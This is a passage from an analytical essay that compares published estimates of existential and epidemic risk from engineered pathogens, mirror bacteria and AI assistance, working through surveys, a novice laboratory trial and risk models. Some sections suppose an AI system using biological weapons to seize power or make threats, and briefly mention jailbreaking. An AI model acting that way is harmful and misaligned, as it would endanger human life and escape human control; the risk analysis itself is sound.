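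The figure is for a lifetime, so comparing it with estimates for a century requires a guess at how long a lifetime is. If it means another 50 years and the annual risk is constant, 1 to 3 percent is about 2 to 6 percent over a century. But Snyder-Beattie doesn't expect a constant risk, because he agrees with Wiblin that there is a "window of vulnerability", which opens when someone can make an extremely dangerous weapon and closes when good defences are widespread. If the window closes within 50 years, his figure may already include nearly all of the century's risk. Ord's one in thirty is within the 2 to 6 percent range and just above the 1 to 3 percent range, so he and Snyder-Beattie may not disagree much.

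It is also unclear whether Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1 to 3 percent assumes that anyone carries out his plan for defending against these weapons. Wiblin says Snyder-Beattie's team expects the plan to cut the risk by at least half. Snyder-Beattie came on the programme partly to recruit people for it, and when Wiblin asked, he said he was "possibly" biased towards wanting people to join his field.

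### His reasons

Snyder-Beattie started with state weapons programmes. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet scientists tried to design pathogens that would defeat vaccines and drugs, and he expects 40 more years of technology to make such weapons much more dangerous. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have active programmes today. Wiblin objected that a contagious weapon would spread back to the country that used it. Snyder-Beattie called this a strong argument, but pointed out that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on smallpox anyway. He thinks the Soviet programme, with perhaps as much as 1 percent of the defence budget, had developed its own bureaucratic interests and was no longer guided by what would be useful in a war.

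The Soviet programme is good evidence that a state might build an irrational weapon, but weaker evidence that a state could build one that kills everyone, since the programme never came close. One of its smallpox tests infected people on a fishing boat, and quarantine and vaccination contained the outbreak. Snyder-Beattie attributes the limited damage from such accidents to the weapons of the time, though a sceptic could equally credit public health.

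His next reason is that even a very deadly disease could avoid burning itself out if it killed people long after they had passed it on. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it had spread for decades before anyone discovered it. An airborne disease with a similar delay might infect most of the world before doctors noticed it. HIV shows that a long delay is possible, but not that anyone could combine one with rapid spread through the air, and Fodor doubted that biologists would learn to combine properties so freely. Metagenomic sequencing, which Ord also favours, could reveal a hidden disease. Snyder-Beattie funds a sequencing project that expected to be able, by the end of 2025, to detect one before it had infected 1 percent of the population. He called that "not very good", but 99 percent of people would still be uninfected and could be protected.

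He also worries about pathogens that persist in the environment, as the fungal infections that have wiped out some frog species do. In a later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, he writes that extinction might require a lot of infection from the environment, because otherwise people could survive by staying away from one another. This answers the forecasters who pointed to isolated tribes better than Ord's reply does, since a tribe can't isolate itself from soil and dust. But he thinks attacks that rely on person-to-person spread, which are less likely to kill everyone, are probably much easier to carry out.

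The remaining reason is that civilisation may be fragile. Snyder-Beattie compares it to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay up. In *The Four Pillars*, the written version of his plan, he cites studies suggesting that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to keep going out to work to prevent infrastructure from collapsing. If too many of them died or stayed at home, people who had never been infected could lose power and clean water.

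His own team's research makes collapse from crop loss look less likely, at least in the United States. A colleague studied what would happen if every crop died and none could ever grow again. He found that the country had about 18 months of food, including animal feed, and could then feed its whole population for 500 years on bacteria grown with natural gas. Other countries are worse placed, and many in Europe have closer to six months of food. A society in chaos might also fail to produce food even if it had the means. Still, a disaster that sounds certain to end civilisation can turn out to be survivable when someone does the calculations.

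In a later post, Snyder-Beattie writes that the more he has learned, the less likely he thinks it is that a biological threat would cause extinction directly, even in exotic cases. Most of the existential risk now seems to him to be indirect, through a collapse from which survivors can't rebuild, or through AI systems that use biological weapons to take power or make threats. He gives no new total. If he still believes 1 to 3 percent, and "most" means more than half, then the risk of direct extinction is less than 0.5 to 1.5 percent. He also assumes that technology accounts for more than 99 percent of the biological risks that could threaten extinction, so his total is almost entirely about engineered pathogens.

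### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose proteins, DNA and other molecules with left- and right-handed forms are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could infect people, many animals and possibly plants, and persist in the environment.

According to the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* of December 2024, mirror bacteria couldn't evolve from existing life, but making them will become more feasible as science advances. Several laboratories had been interested in making them out of curiosity. Most of the scientists who once wanted to build them have turned against the idea, and Snyder-Beattie credits them with establishing a taboo. When Wiblin asked how much this had reduced the risk of a release over the next 50 years, Snyder-Beattie said by "maybe a factor of two, factor of four". He had previously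 put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 percent, and he now thought it might be down to 0.25 percent.

The last figure is lower than most of the combinations his other figures allow:

| Earlier estimate | Divided by two | Divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Only the lowest starting point combined with the largest reduction gives 0.25 percent. Starting from 2 percent would require a reduction by a factor of eight. A reader who wants a single number consistent with everything Snyder-Beattie said could reasonably use 0.5 percent, which is also 1.5 percent divided by three.

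The choice affects how much of his total comes from other biological risks. If mirror bacteria account for 0.25 percentage points, the other risks account for 0.75 to 2.75. If mirror bacteria account for 1 point, the others account for zero to 2, and the lower end would imply no risk from the state weapons and engineered viruses he had just described.

This subtraction assumes that the 1 to 3 percent already accounts for the taboo. If it does, and mirror bacteria now contribute 0.25 percent, his earlier total would have been about 1.75 to 4.75 percent, with roughly half of it from mirror bacteria. If he was instead quoting an older total without adjusting it, subtracting his earlier estimate for mirror bacteria, low from low and high from high, leaves zero to 1 percent for other risks. Adding back 0.25 percent gives a current total of 0.25 to 1.25 percent. He probably meant the 1 to 3 percent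 as his present view, since he gave it as one, but he didn't connect the two estimates.

He also said that if someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, the chance of a catastrophe would probably be more than 10 percent but not more than 80 percent. This is a different kind of probability, because it takes the release for granted:

chance of extinction = chance of release × chance that a release causes extinction

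If every such catastrophe ends in extinction, a 0.25 percent chance of extinction implies a chance of release between about 0.3 percent (if a release is 80 percent likely to be catastrophic) and 2.5 percent (if it is 10 percent likely). His earlier estimate of 1 to 2 percent would have implied a chance of release between 1.25 and 20 percent. If some people survive most such catastrophes, the chance of release must be higher in each case.

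The taboo can only affect the chance of release, and it mainly affects scientists who would respect it. If it eliminated the risk from those scientists and left the rest unchanged, a two- to fourfold reduction would mean they had accounted for between half and three quarters of the original risk. The rest would come from people who ignore the taboo. Some scientists estimate that making mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million, which Snyder-Beattie compares with the roughly $3 million that Aum Shinrikyo spent each year on chemical and biological weapons. He also doubts that a state would find mirror bacteria suitable as a deterrent, because it could hardly test them and they would kill its own leaders.

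Other people think the danger was small to begin with. A presentation on the National Academies website concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is hard to evaluate but "likely much lower than has been argued". Scientists in general may also be further from agreement than those who work in the area, whom Snyder-Beattie describes as nearly unanimous. One reader of an article by James Smith, who considers mirror bacteria a preventable threat, was impressed by the shift in scientific consensus but had found that many mainstream biologists dismiss the subject. The 10 to 80 percent is too high if those biologists are right. But biologists who see no danger also have little reason to observe the taboo, which is a problem if they are wrong.

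Snyder-Beattie has also become more optimistic about surviving a release. In the interview, he gave ordinary reusable respirators a "decent chance" of being enough to keep people alive. In the later post, he writes that existing respirators and air filters seem sufficient to protect a household even from mirror bacteria. He had once imagined that survival might require spacesuits and airlocks. He doesn't yet know whether enough people could have this equipment to keep society running. If they could, the chance that a release causes extinction would fall too, and 0.25 percent might be too high even by his own reasoning.

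### Where AI comes into the estimate

Snyder-Beattie agreed with Wiblin that AI could help attackers, especially through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Wiblin suggested that a few dozen people might eventually do what once took a Soviet programme with thousands of staff. Snyder-Beattie found this troubling but not inevitable, because even an attacker with excellent instructions has to obtain physical materials, such as DNA, whose manufacturers can screen orders, and do difficult laboratory work correctly.

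AI could also make it easier to create mirror bacteria, which are now out of reach. In what Snyder-Beattie calls the nightmare scenario, scientists agree never to make a whole organism but develop all the components. AI systems could then guide someone through the remaining steps, and the task might become quite accessible over a few decades. The taboo may therefore have only postponed some of the risk, and his 0.25 percent estimate presumably includes some help from AI.

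Finally, an AI system could use biological weapons itself. Snyder-Beattie thinks even a system that was far from all-powerful might take that risk if it expected rival laboratories to build stronger systems soon.

He expects AI to help defenders too, but perhaps too late. An AI system can design a weapon faster than factories can produce masks and filters, so attackers could have an advantage for a time even if defenders had the better AI systems. In the longer run, he suspects medicine may favour defenders, because anything that copies itself has working parts that a drug could block, and future AI might find such drugs quickly. AI's share of the risk could therefore be large at first and later shrink or become negative.

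He puts no number on any of this, so nobody can calculate AI's share of his 1 to 3 percent. The interview mentions a 30 percent chance of extinction from AI, but only as a supposition. He argued that someone who believed it could still have good reason to work on biology, because far fewer people do and the solutions are clearer. He also said he didn't think AI was more than ten times as important as biology. At 30 percent, that holds only at the top of his range, since 30 percent is ten times 3 percent but thirty times 1 percent.

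### The gap with the 2017 paper

The highest risk estimate from the 2017 paper's own models was 0.019 percent per century. His 2025 estimate is about 50 to 160 times as high, and if the lifetime it covers is 50 years, the gap is twice as large. The 2017 paper also used a survey estimate of 2 percent by 2100, which is in the middle of his new range.

Snyder-Beattie may not have changed his mind much. In their 2017 paper, he and Millett said they left out the spread of advanced biotechnology because including it would mean relying on qualitative arguments, which readers would find far more contentious. They also warned that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. His 2025 figure looks like the sort of judgement they kept out of the paper, and he could well have given a similar one in 2017 if asked.

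The change in wording could account for much of the difference. The model assumed that only a tenth of biological attacks and wars that killed more than 5 billion people would lead to extinction. All of them would surely "threaten human survival", and counting them all raises the figure from 0.019 to 0.19 percent. Adding 0.25 percent for mirror bacteria, which the paper didn't cover, brings the total to about 0.44 percent, still less than half of the bottom of his range.

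The rest has to come from cheaper biotechnology, AI or some other danger that doesn't show up in past attacks. For growth in the annual risk alone to raise the original 0.019 percent to 1 percent within 50 years, the annual risk would have to double about every five years. That isn't absurd given how quickly the technology's costs have fallen, but neither the paper nor the interview gives evidence for any particular rate.

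The new range is also close to the 1 to 3.3 percent that Thorstad had found among leading effective altruists. Snyder-Beattie's estimate is hardly independent of theirs, but he has had more reason than most to examine the details because he decides where the grants go. Examining them made him more doubtful about direct extinction.

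## Estimates of how much AI raises the risk of an epidemic

Snyder-Beattie did not estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Other researchers have published estimates since 2025, but only for epidemics that kill at least 10,000 or 100,000 people. Even 100,000 deaths would be only about one person in 80,000 worldwide.

### The 2025 survey of experts

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts were a stronger panel than the seven who supplied the 2022 tournament's biorisk median. Most had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME story reposted by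 WISH Pittsburgh.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent for the year. The institute then asked what the risk would be in each of 13 scenarios in which large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had reached a particular ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median estimate for that scenario was 1.5 percent, so AI's share of the risk would be (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5, or 80 percent.

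The superforecasters' answers appear in *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures. The post also gives the medians for a scenario in which AI provides much more practical help, enabling a tenth of non-experts to make an influenza virus, writing plausible attack plans and helping people obtain the DNA they need.

| Scenario | Group | Risk in 2028, overall | Risk in the scenario | AI's share |
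|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on the test | Experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% | 46% |
| AI gives novices practical help | Experts | 0.3% | 2.3% | 87% |
| AI gives novices practical help | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3% | 87% |

The two groups' results were similar for the practical scenario but not for the virology test, where the experts raised their estimates of the risk fivefold and the superforecasters less than twofold. The institute's summary nevertheless describes the results as similar. The groups apparently agreed on how dangerous it would be if AI helped novices in a laboratory, but disagreed on how much a written test reveals about whether it would.

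The experts' answers are also a little odd. Their median was 1.25 percent for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, slightly lower than for the written test. That ability ought to be far more alarming than a good score on multiple-choice questions. The difference is small and may be noise, but the experts seem to have given roughly the same answer to any scenario in which AI had become good at biology.

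### What the 80 percent assumes

The 0.3 percent isn't a forecast for a world without AI. Like the tournament's forecasts, it already includes whatever help from AI each expert expected. Take an expert who gave both median answers and thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model would pass the virology test in time. If x is the risk in the case where no model passes:

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × x = 0.3%

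This makes x about 0.17 percent, and AI's share in the scenario rises from 80 to 89 percent. In the same equation, a 20 percent chance of AI passing the test would account for the whole 0.3 percent, so an expert who gave both answers must have thought that AI probably wouldn't pass for some time.

Most participants thought so, and expected it to take until after 2030. But in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top team. It scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 percent. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the 13 abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

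The fact that a model has passed the test doesn't imply that the experts' forecast is now 1.5 percent. An expert who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s probably imagined that any AI able to pass it would be far more capable in other ways too. When a model from early 2025 passed, the expert could accept the higher risk or decide that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than it had seemed. The institute's later survey suggests that forecasters mostly decided the test was less reliable. The survey began after August 2025, with a different group of experts and superforecasters, and the median for the same kind of epidemic in the same year was again 0.3 percent. Some of those people may not have known about o3's result, but few of them can have treated it as a reason to multiply the risk by five.

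In the survey's scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Compared with the 0.3 percent risk without AI, AI's share of the remaining risk appears to be 25 percent. That is probably too low, because screening would also stop attackers who don't use AI. The risk without AI would then be below 0.3 percent, and AI would account for more of the 0.4 percent.

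These safeguards work only if attackers can't switch to a model that lacks them. The experts also considered requiring the most advanced models to stay closed, so nobody outside the company can download them. *AI and Biological Risk* argues that openly available models were probably already good enough to help experts with known weapons, and a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

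### The laboratory trial

The virology result did not show whether a novice could use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work. One researcher set out to answer this with the non-profit Active Site, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the researcher's account. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

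In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the usual safety filters switched off. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use a language model, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

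Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. Their median forecasts were:

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
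| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts of the success rate were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they predicted AI's effect on that rate better than the superforecasters did. The virologists expected models to raise it by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected models to double it.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, language models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues afterwards got a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. On a typical task, people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also got further, with a larger share of them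 completing each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Language models probably helped a little, and almost certainly didn't make success five times as likely.

The models in the trial may have helped so little partly because they often recommended the wrong materials for the task that required the most analysis, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, the people with models thought less of them, while the people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

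### How the forecasters revised their estimates

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. They counted only outbreaks that people caused, by accident or on purpose, and that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

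This is a small change for people who had expected models to more than double the success rate. One possible reason is that most of them hadn't assumed much help from AI when they estimated the risk for 2028. Another is that they were thinking of the models of 2028 and saw little reason to care about those of 2025.

The disagreement among the forecasters matters more than the change. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or lower and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold spread. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen the results and one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

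Parry and colleagues also estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25 percent of people with models succeeded and only 5 percent of those without, the median risk would be 0.7 percent. If half of the people with models succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. If only 5 percent of them succeeded, the risk would stay at 0.3 percent. Measured against that baseline, AI's share of the risk would be 57 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second.

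These shares seem more useful than the 80 percent from the virology test, because they depend on something researchers can measure in a laboratory. It makes sense that a fivefold gain in skill would little more than double the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points comes from accidents and from well-trained attackers, who don't need the help, and the other 0.1 from novices. Multiplying only the novices' part by five gives a total of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 percent.

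The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecasts for the success rate with models were 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They had already seen one disappointing trial, but similar forecasters had predicted AI's result on the virology test at least five years too late. Forecasters have so far underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in the laboratory, so it is hard to know which way to correct their next forecast.

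### Results since the trial

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, which are much more capable than the ones Active Site used. The studies that have appeared mostly involve computers and written plans.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that the novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review compares this with Active Site's result and concludes that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with lab work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. If so, a trial of novices would understate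 AI's effect on the people most likely to succeed.

The AI developer Reflection ran a trial before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The evidence for this is weak, because the trial had only a few participants and one large outlier, and because comparing two AI models does little to show what either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

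### A model of lone attackers

Unlike the surveys, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates risk by breaking it into steps. It covers one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti wrote it for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and later became a senior author of the laboratory trial.

His model counts the people who could afford to try, then applies the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would get past other obstacles such as the police, and the share who would want to do it in a given year. He then compares the present with a future in which AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. An arrow marks each input that AI changes:

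| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's table labels the third row as people who would be caught, but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed. For science graduates today, he multiplies 20 million × 1% × 26% to get 52,000 capable people. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make about 0.0016 attempts a year. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attempts would cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, so graduates add about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk.

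He adds the three groups, allows for uncertainty in every input, and gets 0.15 percent a year now and 1.0 percent with the AI coach. AI's share is therefore 85 percent. His 90 percent ranges run from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the coach and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it.

The assumption that matters most is that AI would let an extra 10 percent of science graduates make the virus. The rounded inputs in the table give slightly different totals from Righetti's, but they show what each change adds:

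| Changes made | Risk per year | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | n/a |
| 11% of science graduates can make the virus | 0.47% | 66% |
| More people in the other two groups can too | 0.69% | 76% |
| People without a biology PhD are also twice as willing to try | 1.14% | 86% |

By Righetti's definition, AI reaches this level when a trial finds that it raises graduates' success rate at the full procedure by 10 percentage points over three months, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He didn't predict that this would happen. In Active Site's trial, which was shorter and used a simplified version of the work, the success rate didn't rise. So the 1.0 percent was not an estimate of the risk from the AI models of mid-2025, and whether it applies to today's models depends on trials that nobody has published.

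There is even less evidence that willingness would double. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, which is plausible. But nobody has measured this, and he had trouble estimating even how many would try today. The estimate is about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year based on past cases and 0.1 based on a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents, while some people in his survey answered 100. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

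Much of this uncertainty does not affect AI's share of the risk. If everyone is ten times as willing to attack as Righetti thinks, the risk is ten times as high both with and without AI, so AI's share stays at 86 percent. The share does depend on how willing biology PhDs are compared with everyone else, since many of them could make a virus without AI. If only their willingness changes, AI's share falls to 62 percent at the top of Righetti's range, 3 per million, and rises to 94 percent at the bottom, 0.03 per million.

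Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 percent without the coach and 0.6 percent with it. This puts AI's share at 83 percent, close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers and reasons. They also disagreed with each other a good deal more than the medians suggest, and some of their ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

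His result also shouldn't count as independent support for the 2025 survey. He set several inputs from that survey's answers, and the institute recommended his superforecasters because they had given good answers to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, calls checking such estimates against real outcomes a key unsolved problem. There have been no epidemics of this kind to check them against.

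### From an epidemic to an existential catastrophe

Connecting these figures with the ones in earlier sections requires an estimate of the share of human-caused epidemics that would become existential catastrophes, which nobody appears to have published. *AI and Biological Risk* said that a forecast of the yearly chance of AI-enabled biological catastrophes was in progress, but no second part with that forecast is easy to find. The forecast might not have supplied the share anyway, because the paper discussed epidemics of the same size as those in the 2025 survey.

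It is possible to work backwards and ask what the share would have to be. At a constant 0.3 percent a year, there would be an average of 0.3 of these epidemics in a century. For Ord's one in thirty to be right, about 11 percent of them would have to be existential:

(1 ÷ 30) ÷ 0.3 = 0.11

A risk of 1.5 percent a year implies an average of 1.5 epidemics a century, and about 2.2 percent of such epidemics would have to be existential catastrophes. The same calculation gives very different results for other estimates. The tournament rows cover the 78 years from 2022 to 2100.

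| Estimate | Share needed at 0.3% a year | Share needed at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 1 in 9 | 1 in 45 |
| Tournament biorisk experts, extinction | 1 in 23 | 1 in 120 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Fodor, extinction | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 750,000 |

Ord's estimate requires that about one in nine epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths ends in the permanent ruin of humanity. That share looks high, since most of the epidemics the forecasters had in mind were probably far less severe. But the calculation assumes that a forecast for 2028 holds for a hundred years, and Ord expects the danger to grow as biotechnology spreads. If the rate of such epidemics averaged 3 percent a year over the century, his estimate would require only about one in 90 to end that way.

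The calculation also assumes that every existential pandemic would first count as one of these epidemics. Almost any disease that could end civilisation would kill more than 100,000 people, but the surveys asked about epidemics that people cause. A forecaster could reasonably have left out a pandemic started by an AI system acting on its own, and might not have thought of mirror bacteria that spread through soil.

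One practical reason researchers don't estimate AI's share of the risk is that past outbreaks provide almost no evidence about the most extreme ones. Righetti's estimate of the average death toll, based on natural pandemics, is 2.5 million, with a 90 percent range from 100,000 to 10 million. It describes the average outbreak, not the worst one. Extending his curve anyway gives a chance of less than one in a billion that an outbreak would pass 5 billion deaths. If deaths instead follow the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, the chance is millions of times higher, with about one in 220 epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths going on to pass 5 billion.

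For the same reason, the 80 percent does not necessarily apply to existential risk. Suppose AI raises the rate of epidemics from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year, so that AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points. If these extra epidemics are as likely as the others to cause an existential catastrophe, AI's share of the existential risk is also 80 percent. If they are a tenth as likely, its share is 29 percent, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 98 percent.

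AI's share of the existential risk could be lower or higher than 80 percent. It would be well below 80 percent if AI mainly helped novices follow known procedures, because they would probably make known viruses, and known viruses don't end civilisations. But AI might also help experts design something much worse than anything in nature. When Righetti assumed that AI also helps discover new viruses, the risk of an epidemic rose only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent a year, but expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Without any of this help, expected deaths were 2,000 a year. In this scenario, AI accounted for 88 percent of the epidemics and 96 percent of the deaths.

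Even in that scenario, the top of his range for the average death toll was 100 million, a little over 1 percent of humanity. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. There is more reason for that worry when the concern is existential risk, because hardly any novice could make a pathogen that no one has made before. The laboratory trial doesn't show how much AI helps sophisticated attackers, because all its participants were beginners.

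## AI-risk estimates that contain biological attack

Epidemic forecasters start with the risk from disease and ask how much AI adds to it. People who forecast AI catastrophe usually give one probability for everything AI might cause, which can include deaths from an engineered pathogen, and they rarely say how much of the total is biological. The biological share could be large. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at one in ten within a century. If a third of that risk depended on a pathogen, that third would be one in 30, the same as his figure for all engineered pandemics.

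### What Ord's one in ten covers

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird could find no precise definition of "unaligned" in the book, and he listed five kinds of AI failure that the estimate might cover. A pathogen could play a part in most of them:

| What goes wrong | How a pathogen could come in |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't trying to do what its operators want | It uses a pathogen to take power |
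| The AI is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake | It causes a laboratory accident |
| The AI does what its operators want, and they want to harm others | It helps them carry out an attack |
| The AI follows the values people believe they hold, but those values are wrong | Probably not at all |
| The AI has no goals of its own, but its use makes the world less stable | It sets off a race to build biological weapons |

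Most of Ord's discussion is about an AI system seizing control, which he finds the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he also warns that a system's builders might be trying to win a war or maximise profits rather than align it with human values. Later in the chapter he mentions a slow handover of power to AI systems and "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems", and says that experts disagree about which threat is greatest. He doesn't say whether his one-in-ten estimate includes these other threats.

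Aird thought the figure might cover all five kinds of failure, it might cover only some because Ord considered the rest negligible, or Ord might have left out some serious risks without estimating them. The second possibility seems unlikely, since Ord's table has a row for a risk of one in a billion. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds could contribute substantially. If Aird is right and Ord left some out, the total risk from AI is higher than one in ten.

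Ord's one in ten estimate for unaligned AI probably leaves out most AI-assisted bioterrorism, which fits more naturally in his pandemic estimate. The best evidence is his short calculation for the one in ten, which defines the catastrophe as humanity losing control of its future to AI. That definition fits the word "unaligned" and mostly excludes ordinary misuse, because a terrorist who planned an attack with a chatbot's help would not have given AI control of humanity's future.

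Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI includes any takeover in which the AI uses a pathogen, and nobody can work out what share of the total those takeovers make up. The share might be small, because he also counts takeovers in which the AI keeps people alive.

### A 12 percent estimate in two halves

One published estimate, from an essay entered in a 2023 AI contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does divide up the risk. The entrants assumed that by 2070 someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. On that assumption, they put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at 11.7 percent. Of that, 5.7 points come from loss of control and 6.0 from everything else, including pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely or more severe.

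They took their starting total from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. Its forecasters gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100. They also gave a 46 percent chance that such a catastrophe, if it came, would be due to AI:

0.38 × 0.46 = 17%

The entrants divided this by 65 percent, their estimated chance of AGI by 2070, and got a 26 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then.

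To split the 26 percent, they built a tree of 16 scenarios from four questions: whether companies and countries compete at all costs, whether AI improves very quickly once it reaches human level, whether one system or several end up dominant, and whether the systems are aligned. They guessed a probability for each branch, such as 60 percent for intense competition. Then they guessed how much of the catastrophe risk in each scenario came from loss of control, and how often humanity would fail to recover. The totals were:

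| | Share of AI catastrophes | Share of those that are permanent | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 35% | About 63% | 5.7% |
| Other routes | 65% | About 35% | 6.0% |

The halves are nearly equal because the entrants guessed that loss of control would cause fewer catastrophes but that humanity would recover from them less often. They never put loss of control's share of the risk above 70 percent, but put the other routes' share as high as 99 percent. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would nearly always mean loss of control would get a very different split from the same tree.

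Another problem is that the starting total may exclude misuse. The Metaculus question, by Tamay in *Ragnarök Question Series*, is whether a catastrophe will be due to an AI "failure-mode". Forecasters could reasonably have excluded a terrorist whose AI worked as intended, yet the entrants assigned 65 percent of the resulting probability to routes other than loss of control. If the forecasters counted only loss of control, all 26 percent belongs there, and the existential risk from loss of control alone is about 16 percent, before adding misuse. The forecast also later fell from 46 to 35 percent, which would lower the 11.7 percent to about 9.

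The entrants say their result compares well with a 12 percent figure they also derived from Metaculus forecasts. But only their result assumes that someone builds AGI, and multiplying it by the 65 percent chance of AGI reduces it to 7.6 percent. Agreement between the two figures would have been weak confirmation anyway, because both calculations start from the same 17 percent.

The estimate has no separate number for biology, which shares the 6.0 percent with nuclear war, other conflicts, lasting totalitarian rule, the decay of public reasoning and futures that fall short of what humanity could achieve. The starting total covered disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and several of these outcomes need not kill anyone, so pandemics and wars probably account for more of the 6.0 percent than an even split would give them. If biology made up a third of it, AI-assisted pandemics would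 contribute 2 percent. The other half of the estimate could also include biological deaths, because the entrants counted any mixture of misaligned AI and another danger as loss of control.

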